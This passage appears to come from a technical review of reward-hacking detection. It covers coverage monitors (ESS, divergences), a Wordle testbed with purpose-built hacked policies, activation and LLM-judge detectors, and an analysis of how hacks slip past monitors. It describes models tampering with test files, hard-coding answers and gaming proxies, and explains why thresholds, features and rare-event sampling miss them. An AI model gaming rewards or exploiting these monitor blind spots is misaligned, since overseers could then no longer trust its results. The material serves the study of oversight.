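| Sequence detectors | No | Not without first turning the text into numbers | Yes, especially if they use a window or a running total | No |

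## Do coverage monitors separate hacked policies from improved ones?

In the tests so far, coverage monitors have been better at detecting change than at detecting hacking. An improved policy can set off the same alarm as a hacked one, and a worse policy can go undetected. Some detectors for language models do separate hacked responses from ordinary ones, but they use information about people's preferences or known hacks, which a comparison with old behaviour doesn't provide.

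### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues wanted a detector because hacking could begin without warning. They trained policies on nine flawed proxies, and in five cases the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those five it fell abruptly at a certain network size, so results from slightly smaller networks gave little sign of the drop.

Their benchmark, Polynomaly, has five tasks from the traffic and pandemic simulators. For each task, they trained networks of various sizes and estimated every policy's true reward from 5 runs in the traffic simulator or 32 in the pandemic simulator. One author labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the other policies. They left out the ambiguous policies, which makes detection easier than in real monitoring, and kept 74, of which 38 were problematic.

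A detector receives one trusted policy per task, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable true reward. It has to classify the other policies without seeing their true rewards. The baseline detectors run the candidate and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ that the trusted policy gives in the same state. One of the measures is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is

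$$H(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a\left(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)}\right)^2$$

The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of $p$ and $q$ from the midpoint between them. Both are zero when the policies match, and both have an upper limit, so very thin coverage raises them much less than it raises a density ratio. In the ramp example, if the reference policy stops one car in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the chi-squared divergence becomes about a hundred times as large, but the Hellinger distance grows by only about 40 per cent.

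The detectors score each policy by either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling problematic policies from acceptable ones, where 50 per cent is chance.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
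| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

In the on-ramp example (third row), the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence was higher for the problematic policy in only 59 of the 112 possible pairs, little better than chance. One possible reason is that the trusted policy for this task was a network with a single layer of four units, so larger networks may differ from it in many ways whether or not they stop cars.

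No detector did well on every task. The range was the best measure in the third and fifth tasks and the worst in the other three, and a designer without labels could not have known which measure to use. The scores are also imprecise because there are so few policies, with a standard error of about 10 to 17 percentage points each by a standard approximation.

Pan and colleagues also reported each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. These scores make the detectors look better than they are. All three detectors scored 0.824 in the first task, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. Across the benchmark, 5 of the 15 F-1 scores equal the score from flagging every policy.

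Later benchmarks have mostly tested other things. Mittag and colleagues, for instance, kept the policy fixed. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) does treat hacking as an anomaly, but it has language models look for outliers in a cluster of coding attempts, much like the group that reinforcement learning generates for each task. Each attempt is therefore compared with other attempts, not with a trusted policy, and if most attempts in a cluster were hacks, an honest one might look like the outlier.

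### The Wordle experiment

Roussel's *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (LessWrong, August 2026) revisited the comparison with a trusted policy. Roussel asked whether logs from one policy could show that another was hacked, or only that it was different.

Roussel used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about half a billion parameters, and limited its guesses to a list of 156 words. With so few words, Roussel could calculate the exact probability of every guess under every policy, so errors in estimating the density ratio did not affect the results. The game also took little enough compute that Roussel could run each candidate and measure its proxy score and graded truth directly.

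The untrained model solved too few games to learn from reinforcement alone, so Roussel first fine-tuned it on 24,000 examples from a scripted player that favoured words consistent with the clues so far. All the other policies were derived from this fine-tuned model. Roussel trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for solving games, to produce the logging policy. The logging policy then recorded 2,000 episodes while exploring other words 15 per cent of the time. Roussel decided in advance that any candidate with an ESS below 0.05 would raise the alarm.

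### Seven failed attempts to train a hacker

Roussel first tried to produce hacked policies by training the ancestor on flawed proxies with reinforcement learning, but all seven attempts failed. In the first four, the proxy was an average score for coloured tiles, and training on it made the model better at Wordle. The third and fourth policies solved 66.5 and 68.0 per cent of their games, compared with 57.5 per cent for the ancestor. Roussel calculated that exploiting these proxies would score only about 0.03 or 0.04 more than playing normally.

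The later attempts rewarded the total tile score instead of the average, so longer games could earn more. Under the proxy that gave extra weight to yellow tiles, a player who prolonged the game could earn about 3.3, compared with about 2 for a fast solver. In the sixth attempt, the average game grew to the full six turns about four-fifths of the way through training but fell to 3.75 by the end, and the final policy had a slightly lower proxy score than the ancestor. The seventh attempt removed the KL penalty that kept the policy near the ancestor, and it also failed.

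After these failures, Roussel had no naturally hacked policy to test, but the policy from the sixth attempt was a useful control. It had been trained under strong pressure to hack but had not ended up hacked, so a monitor that responded to the training method instead of the result would wrongly flag it.

### Hackers built by imitation

Roussel then scripted a second player that chose the words it expected to score highest on the yellow-heavy proxy, and fine-tuned the ancestor to imitate it. A version trained on 16,000 examples, here called the strong hacker, raised its proxy score to 0.521 but solved only 12.5 per cent of its games. A version trained on 4,000 examples, the mild hacker, solved 24 per cent.

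To create a subtler hack, Roussel had the scripted player pursue the proxy in the early turns and then switch to solving the game. The policy that learned from this player, the solving hacker, had a higher solve rate than the ancestor but lower graded truth, as described earlier.

An earlier version of this policy, called HL, switched to solving after four turns. It seemed hacked at first because its graded truth was 0.051 below the ancestor's. Roussel then found that the policies had been given different secret words, because the same random number generator chose the words and sampled the guesses. After fixing this, Roussel trained two more policies with the same recipe, and their graded truth differed from the ancestor's by −0.002 and +0.002. The first result had been luck, and Roussel withdrew the claim that HL was hacked.

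The comparison also needed three policies that were not hacked. For the first, a benign drift policy, Roussel repeated the logging policy's training with a different random seed and slightly different settings. The second, an improver, was trained on another 24,000 examples from the original scripted player, and its graded truth rose to 0.527, about twice the ancestor's. The third was the degraded policy from the second section, which had become worse on both the proxy and the truth.

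### What the alarm caught

The table gives the results for all eight policies. The last two columns compare the proxy score Roussel estimated from the log with the score from running the policy.

| Policy | Graded truth against the ancestor | ESS | Floor fraction | Proxy estimated from log | Proxy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | About the same | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
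| Sixth attempt, not hacked | Slightly lower | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Degraded | Lower | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Improver | Much higher | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| HL (retracted) | About the same | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Solving hacker | Lower | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Strong hacker | Much lower | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Mild hacker | Much lower | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.321 | 0.443 |

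The ESS alarm went off for all three hackers, but also for the improver and HL, so two of its five alarms were false if the aim was to detect hacking. It didn't go off for the degraded policy. Roussel had predicted that the improver would fall below the threshold, but had expected the degraded policy to fall below it too. After seeing the result, Roussel suggested that the degraded policy may have stayed above the threshold because it differed from the logging policy in many small ways instead of having one strong new tendency.

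A lower threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. A threshold of 0.01 would have cleared the improver but not HL, whose ESS was as low as the hackers'. Roussel kept the original threshold because choosing a new one to fit the results would have repeated the kind of mistake that had made HL look hacked.

ESS worked better as a guide to when estimates from the log could be trusted. For the three policies above the threshold, the estimated proxy scores in the table were within about 0.015 of the measured scores. The alarm's failure to flag the degraded policy was therefore less serious, because the policy's estimated proxy score was correctly below the logging policy's 0.396. For policies below the threshold, the errors ranged from zero to 0.12. The estimates for the improver and the strong hacker were correct to three decimal places, but nobody could have known this without running the policies.

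### The floor fraction

The floor fraction, the share of a policy's guesses made at the logging policy's minimum probability, was more promising. It was at most 5 per cent for the benign drift, the sixth attempt and the improver, and 15 or 16 per cent for the hackers. The improver's low ESS shows that it had moved a long way from the logging policy, but nearly all its guesses were words that the logging policy might well have chosen. Roussel suggests using the floor fraction to decide which distant policies to evaluate first, but does not claim that it detects hacking.

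HL weakens the pattern because its floor fraction was 0.12, the same as the degraded policy's, even though its graded truth had not fallen in the two corrected runs and it solved over three-quarters of its games. A threshold just above 0.05 would flag HL, which was no worse than the ancestor. A threshold between 0.12 and 0.15 would still separate the hackers from everything else, but the gap is small. If each figure came from about 1,000 guesses (200 games of five turns), the gap would be only about twice its standard error.

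HL also shows why a high floor fraction doesn't always mean lower graded truth. HL and the solving hacker learned from the same kind of scripted player, except that HL's player switched to solving half a turn earlier. Both policies opened with words the logging policy rarely used, so both had high floor fractions. Whether graded truth fell depended on how long they delayed solving the game, which the floor fraction doesn't measure.

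The floor fraction may instead have distinguished between sources of training. All five policies with a floor fraction above 0.05 had learned to imitate games that were played or selected for a high proxy score. The other three had learned from reinforcement learning or from the same scripted solver as the ancestor. These sources could produce different floor fractions because players with different aims prefer different words. To rule this out, Roussel would have needed an honest policy with unusual word preferences or a hacker that used familiar words, but built neither. Roussel notes that either could break the pattern and isn't sure whether such policies can exist in Wordle.

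### Comparing policies at the same distance

A measure may separate a hacker from the benign drift policy only because the hacker has moved farther from the logging policy. Roussel therefore tried to create a benign policy as far from the logging policy as each hacker, with distance measured by the variance of the importance weights. He did this by changing the drift policy's temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random when raised. Two policies counted as matched if their variances were within a factor of two of each other and the adjusted policy still solved at least 85 per cent as many games as the logging policy.

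The drift policy could not be matched to the strong or mild hacker. At temperatures high enough to match the strong hacker, it solved only about a quarter of its games, and even a temperature of 2.6 was not enough to match the mild hacker. It did match the solving hacker at a temperature of 0.8. This less random version of the drift policy was a real improvement, with a graded truth of 0.347, more than a third higher than the logging policy's 0.256.

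Roussel split the log into 20 subsets of 100 games and calculated six diagnostics for both policies on each subset. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic had to separate the two policies and track the gap between estimated proxy and estimated truth. Its correlation with this gap had to exceed its correlation with the weight variance by at least 0.15. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

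| Diagnostic | Policy that looked more abnormal | Correlation with the gap | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | Hacker, in every comparison | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Entropy (how evenly the weight is spread) | Hacker, in every comparison | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Share of weight held by the top 1% of games | Hacker, in every comparison | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Estimated proxy score | Hacker, in 70% of comparisons | 0.04 | 0.32 |
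| Largest weight | Benign policy, in 80% | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| Variance of the weights | Benign policy, in 91% | 0.10 | 1.15 |

None of the six passed. The last two could not have, because passing would have required a correlation above 1. The first three came close, but Roussel points out that the gap for the solving hacker is estimated from the same unstable weights. So ESS and the estimated gap could move together just because both depend on a few heavily weighted games.

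Three diagnostics separated the policies perfectly at a supposedly matched distance, but the distances probably differed, and the diagnostics may have been detecting that difference. If two policies have similar variances and very different ESS, their mean weights must differ. The solving hacker's largest weight was 64 and its ESS was below 0.005, which together imply a mean weight below about 0.32, compared with the 1 expected under good coverage. The log was therefore probably missing most of the hacker's behaviour, and the measured variance understated how far it had moved.

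### How far the Wordle results can be trusted

The Wordle study is a forum post that has not been peer reviewed, although Roussel wrote down several predictions beforehand and reported the ones that failed. The coverage results come from one small model, one logging policy and one random seed, in games of at most six turns. All the hacked policies exploited the same proxy. The 15 per cent exploration rate affects ESS and the floor fraction, so a different rate could give a different pattern.

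The evidence that the solving hacker was hacked is fairly thin too. Its graded truth fell by 0.038 over 200 games, less than the 0.051 drop that had disappeared for HL, though this time all the policies played the same words. It did worse than the ancestor on 35 per cent of the words and better on about 36 per cent, so the fall came from larger losses on some games. Roussel reran the training exactly and got identical results, but an exact rerun does not show how much the outcome would vary.

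Training the hacked policies by imitation probably made them easier to catch. Copying a scripted player with different preferences can change a policy's choices abruptly, while reinforcement learning starts from what the policy already does. The sixth attempt still had an ESS of 0.48 after training on a proxy that rewarded hacking. A policy that gradually learned to hack through such training might have stayed above the threshold. Researchers could test this on hacks that models find for themselves, using *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026). The paper builds exploitable flaws with automatic checks into games from TextArena, which also supplied Roussel's version of Wordle.

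### Distances inside a reward model

The results look better for language models when the monitor measures distance inside a suitable reward model. Miao and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 15 datasets. They first trained each model on ShareGPT conversations and used its responses at this stage as the reference. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on people's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they fitted known patterns, such as excessive caution, straying from the question, or padding and repetition.

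In all four models, the hacked responses were much farther from the reference responses than the normal ones were. During training with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early on and then rose sharply. The win rate of these policies against the reference models, as judged by GPT-4, fell in the later stages. The rise in outliers therefore coincided with a separate sign of declining quality, although GPT-4 judged both.

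Improved policies did not set off this alarm, unlike the improved Wordle policy. The share of outliers stayed low for policies trained with InfoRM, the reward model whose internal vectors were used to compute the distances, and their answers were better. With Llama2, for instance, GPT-4 compared their responses on helpfulness prompts with those of policies trained with a standard reward model. It preferred the InfoRM responses in 58.5 per cent of comparisons and the standard ones in 13.9 per cent. This is some of the best evidence that a distance can separate hacked policies from improved ones.

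In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the separation depended on both the distance measure and the reward model. On the dataset where they compared measures, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses, while straight-line distance and the angle between vectors did not. In the vectors of a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacks. InfoRM is trained to discard whatever doesn't predict people's preferences, so a change in its vectors is more likely to be one that people care about. A monitor that uses these vectors therefore has some information about the true reward, learned from people's judgements, as well as about the reference policy's usual behaviour.

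The hacks in this test were also fairly conspicuous. Repetitive or evasive answers read differently from ordinary conversation, and GPT-4 was checking for exactly these patterns. A fluent answer with a fabricated argument might not be an outlier. Miao and colleagues also dropped the most extreme reference responses before fitting the distance, to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. This narrows the range that counts as ordinary, so the monitor could flag more than the nominal 1 per cent of ordinary responses.

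### Detectors that know what hacking looks like

Another approach is to train a detector on examples of hacking. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a language model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They recorded each copy's activations, the numbers inside the network as it generates text, and used a sparse autoencoder to convert them into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trained a simple classifier to identify from these features which copy was writing. The monitor averages the classifier's output over the whole response to get a probability of hacking, and flags the response if this is at least 0.5.

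Wilhelm and colleagues then tested the monitor on unseen copies trained on mixtures of hacking and ordinary data. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means the monitor's results fully match GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers.

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon3-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
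| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor generalised well to the mixtures, though all the hacking examples came from a single dataset. It may also share a weakness with the coverage classifiers in the previous section. The two copies it learned from were trained on different datasets, so it may have learned to recognise differences in topic or style as well as hacking. Every honest example came from the same dataset of ordinary instructions, so a model fine-tuned on other honest data would be a good test of whether the monitor detects hacking or only unfamiliar training, much as the improver was for ESS.

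A language model can also judge hacking by reading what the candidate did. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined examples from eleven public datasets and asked six language models to classify 5,021 of them as hacked or clean, without extra training. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962. At the same threshold, the two strongest models with complete results flagged 2.2 and 3.5 per cent of clean examples, while the weakest flagged 35 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with Polynomaly's, because they apply to single transcripts instead of whole policies.

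The judges did worse on long tasks involving tools. For the four strongest models with complete results, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the two datasets of such tasks than on the rest, and the share of hacks detected was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues warn that these datasets also differ in length, topic and type of hack, so tool use may not be the cause.

A judge that reads the transcript can notice that a program has rewritten its own tests, whether or not the reference policy ever did so. Coverage doesn't show this, so ESS could not tell Roussel's improver from the hackers. The detectors that did separate hacked from ordinary responses all used more than distance, whether people's preferences, labelled hacks or a description of the task. It is less clear how they would treat a policy like the improver, which is honest and much better than its reference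 but behaves very differently from it.

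## Which hacked policies does a coverage monitor miss?

A coverage monitor misses a hack when the hacked policy resembles the reference in whatever the monitor measures. There is little direct evidence about such hacks. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, all three hacked policies run through the monitor had an ESS of 0.00, and Roussel built none that kept to familiar words. Experiments have shown some causes of a miss, while others are inferred only from the arithmetic of density ratios.

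### Small changes and loose thresholds

A candidate can lose true reward without moving far from its reference. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, the chi-squared divergence is 0.04, and the proxy reward has risen by 0.05 standard deviations. In a task with one decision per episode, ESS is then 1/1.04, or 0.96, which looks like almost perfect coverage. Theorem 5.1 from Laidlaw and colleagues still allows the true reward to fall:

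$$\frac{0.05-0.6\times\sqrt{0.04}}{0.8}=-0.0875$$

The worst-case loss in true reward is 0.076 standard deviations under the sharper geometric bound. If the true reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, and the reference policy fails 5 per cent of its tasks, a loss of that size raises the failure rate to about 6.7 per cent. This would count as hacking under Laidlaw's definition.

A divergence of 0.04 limits any change to 0.2 standard deviations, which suggests that the damage is small. But the limit is much weaker at the lower ESS values that a monitor might use as its threshold. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy reward that has not fallen.

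| ESS | Chi-squared divergence | Largest possible change in true reward (standard deviations) | Largest possible loss, given the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 4.4 | 2.6 |

A change of 4.4 standard deviations can mean that a policy now fails every task. If the reference fails 5 per cent of its tasks and a candidate fails all of them in the same ways, every failure is 20 times as common under the candidate, and ESS is exactly 0.05. A monitor that raises an alarm only when ESS is below 0.05 would miss this candidate.

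Roussel set the Wordle study's ESS threshold at 0.05 to decide when estimates from the log could be trusted. A threshold meant to limit harm would have to be far stricter. Keeping the change within half a standard deviation requires an ESS of at least 0.8, and every policy in the Wordle study fell below that, including the benign drift policy at 0.64.

The loss at an ESS of 0.96 is only calculated, but a larger loss did occur above the threshold. The study's degraded policy had lost about a third of the ancestor's graded truth at an ESS of 0.12, which was still too high to trigger the alarm. The policy was a hack under Laidlaw's definition, though not under Roussel's.

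### References that already contain the hack

The case for coverage monitoring depends on somebody having checked the reference. With language models, the reference is often a model fine-tuned on another model's responses, which may have been checked only with the same automatic tests that later serve as the proxy. Any exploit that passes the tests then enters the reference data as an example of good work.

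Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, asked models to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. Each model received one file with the problem and another with the tests, and could change either. The proxy reward was 1 if the tests passed, and the true reward was 1 if the expression solved the original problem. For fine-tuning data, the researchers collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 per cent of those had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

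They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini responses and repeated the reinforcement learning. These models started with hacking rates close to zero, but two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, ended above 96 per cent. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent. In a further experiment with a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, hacking began earlier when hacks made up a larger share of the data.

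Khalifa and colleagues did not measure coverage, but we can roughly estimate the coverage a monitor would have measured. Suppose the reference policy hacks in 1.2 per cent of its responses, and training changes only the proportion of hacks to other responses.

| Candidate's share of hacks | ESS |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.17 |
| 49% | 0.05 |
| 85% | 0.02 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would catch a complete takeover, but only once about half the responses were hacks. If the reference hacked in more than 5 per cent of its responses, the monitor might never raise an alarm. In practice the alarm would probably come earlier than the table suggests, because the fine-tuned models hacked less often than their training data. Reinforcement learning also seems to have narrowed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to one stereotyped hack, which would raise the divergence further. Monitors that only check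 whether the reference ever does something similar are more likely to miss hacks. The distance to the nearest reference response, for example, could be close to zero for every hack.

Moya and colleagues offer a reason why a few hacks can multiply. In their idealised model of training, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to raise the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses most steeply. The hacked share $q$ of accepted responses grows exactly when

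$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so existing hacks help to produce more. The first term is negative when learning to answer correctly also moves the model away from hacks. In that case, if the directions stay fixed, hacks spread only when their share is above a critical level. This would fit the finding that some models resisted, though nobody has measured these directions in Khalifa's models.

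A model's starting rate of hacking is a poor guide to how soon hacking will become common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and noted when hacks first made up half of the sampled responses. A policy that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach that point than one that hacked less. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of responses sampled for each task, and varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

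Deng and colleagues then fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when hacking would typically begin under eight unseen training recipes for a larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3 per cent, against 23.5 per cent for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. This is useful before a risky run, but the simulator is fitted to responses that a detector has labelled as hacks, so it can't predict exploits that the detector misses.

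Ordinary logs may also omit exploits that a reference model can find. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B each found about 35 per cent of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 per cent of the time, but Qwen3 did so less than 5 per cent. A log of Qwen3 under normal prompts would therefore contain few of the exploits it could find.

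The best remedy for a contaminated reference is to clean the data before fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed every hack from the o4-mini responses and repeated the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate stayed near zero. Its true reward reached about 0.78, higher than with any other remedy they tried. Filtering requires measuring the true reward, but only once, on a fixed set of responses. In Countdown, this takes simple arithmetic. For most real tasks it would take much more work, and the filter would leave in any hack the measure missed.

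### References that rule almost nothing out

A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, including behaviour absent from its training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a model that imitates trusted people a much weaker reference than the people themselves.

The argument concerns an ideal imitator that assigns a weight to every computer program that could have produced the recorded behaviour, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. For any of these programs, another program could behave identically until some simple event that has never happened, then switch to pursuing the highest possible proxy reward. Both programs fit the records equally well because the event isn't in them. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first one's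 weight.

A policy that waits for the event and then pursues the proxy reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits (14 nats). That limit covers the policy's whole lifetime and doesn't depend on how safely the trusted people behaved. More data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

No real system is an ideal imitator, so the paper also reports an experiment that used Mixtral, an open language model, as the reference. An agent was trained to play a teacher in conversation with a student played by Mixtral. The proxy reward was how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

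With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and in 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. After several silences, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. If a monitor scores the candidate's actions under the reference, averaging over the conversation would dilute the few improbable actions near the start. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total KL budget, the agents were silent about as often or more often, even though the divergence per fragment had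 fallen.

At a divergence of 10 nats, the effective sample size (ESS) over whole conversations is at most about 1/22,000 of the number of logged conversations, so an ESS alarm should go off unless the logs happen to contain no silent conversations. An honest policy with the same divergence would also set it off.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would answer a student with repeated silence in even one conversation in 22,000. If so, the 10-nat agents were farther from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is some evidence that a model's probabilities can overstate how well the original data cover a hack. Comparing the candidate with recorded human conversations might reveal the difference, but Cohen and colleagues didn't test this.

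One proposed alternative is a more cautious imitator, which considers every sufficiently plausible account of how the trusted people act and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If three accounts give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true account is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the trusted people. The method is so far only theoretical, because nobody knows how to compute it for a large model. It would also keep a system from useful behaviour that none of the trusted people would have tried.

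### Features that merge different behaviours

A monitor never sees behaviour in full. It works from features, such as a word, an action, a summary of a response or a vector from inside a network. When two behaviours produce the same feature value, the monitor can only see how often they occur together. Let the reference produce them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and let their density ratios be $L_1$ and $L_2$. The ratio for the merged value is

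$$L_{\text{merged}}=\frac{q_1L_1+q_2L_2}{q_1+q_2}$$

This is a weighted average of the two. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so merging can lower the chi-squared divergence but can't raise it. The same is true of KL divergence, and the general result is called the data-processing inequality.

An invented example shows how much can disappear. Both policies fail half of their coding tasks, and the other half divide as follows.

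| Outcome | Reference | Candidate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with working code | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Passes by tampering with the tests | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 |

The divergence is about 8.6 and ESS is about 0.10. Both policies pass the tests half the time, so if the monitor records only whether the tests passed, the divergence is 0 and ESS is 1. More data would not help, because the two policies have the same pass rate.

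Something close to this happened with the hacked policy in the glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used. A monitor that compared insulin doses state by state would have measured a small change, while one that recorded glucose levels would have measured a large one.

A feature can also work for one form of a hack and fail for another. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned and then trained a Qwen2.5-7B model that hacked Countdown almost entirely by changing the test file, which a comparison of files would reveal. They then gave three of their trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and looked for solutions that hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share of hacks had risen from 3 to 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A language model judged which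 solutions were hacks, and its agreement with people was moderate to substantial. A monitor that only watched for edited test files would have missed the hard-coded answers.

Designers can respond by using finer features, but each feature value then has fewer examples behind it, so the density ratios become noisier, and harmless differences in wording start to count as change. At the finest level, where every response is its own category, ESS for long texts collapses for nearly any candidate. The inequality implies that, apart from sampling error, behaviour has changed at least as much as the measured divergence, but a small divergence sets no upper limit on the change.

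### Hacks too rare to appear

Some hacks are missing from the monitor's samples simply because they are rare. If a hack occurs with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

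A policy with no hacks found in 2,000 samples could still hack in 0.15 per cent of uses, or about 1,500 times in a million. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean samples. Those samples would also have to resemble real use, and the person or system checking them would have to recognise the hack.

Whether a policy with a rare hack counts as hacked depends on how much the hack reduces true reward. At a rate of 0.15 per cent, a hack that reduces true reward by 10 standard deviations lowers the average by 0.015 standard deviations, which a genuine improvement elsewhere could easily outweigh. At the same rate, a hack that reduces true reward by 1,000 standard deviations lowers the average by 1.5.

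EleutherAI tried to measure such rates without collecting millions of samples. The researchers studied GPT-OSS 20B at several points while fine-tuning it on exploits, using coding problems with deliberately flawed checks. They started some of the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, counted the exploits that followed, and weighted each by the probability that the model would have written that text itself. In principle, the resulting estimate is correct on average. They compared these estimates with exploit rates from ordinary sampling.

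| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of about 600 to 100,000. They became roughly right only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and by checkpoint 100 the estimate was above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Ordinary sampling found no examples of four exploit types before checkpoint 25, so the accuracy of the earlier estimates is unknown for the rarest cases.

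The weights failed because the opening text led the model towards exploits by an unusual route. The text contained explicit reasoning about exploiting the check, but most early exploits didn't begin that way. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 per cent of the 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, the figure had dropped to 16.7 per cent of 192. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental. Searching the reasoning for such words would also have missed most of the early exploits, so this is another case where the monitored feature doesn't reveal the hack.

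The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. The trend over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the six cases in which exploit rates later passed 10 per cent from the ten in which they didn't. EleutherAI is rightly cautious about this result. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly measured whether the trend could distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that weren't. The hacking also came from fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. A rising estimate might justify a closer look at a training run, but a low one can't show that the run is safe.

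### References that move

A developer might compare each new version of a model with the previous one rather than with a fixed reference, especially if the system changes every week and comparisons with a year-old version always raise an alarm. Each comparison can then show a small change while the total change becomes very large.

Suppose a reference model hacks in 1 per cent of its responses, and each update raises that share as much as a divergence of 0.04 allows while scaling everything else in proportion. The table compares two monitors on the same sequence of models.

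| Updates | Share of hacks | ESS against the previous version | ESS against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
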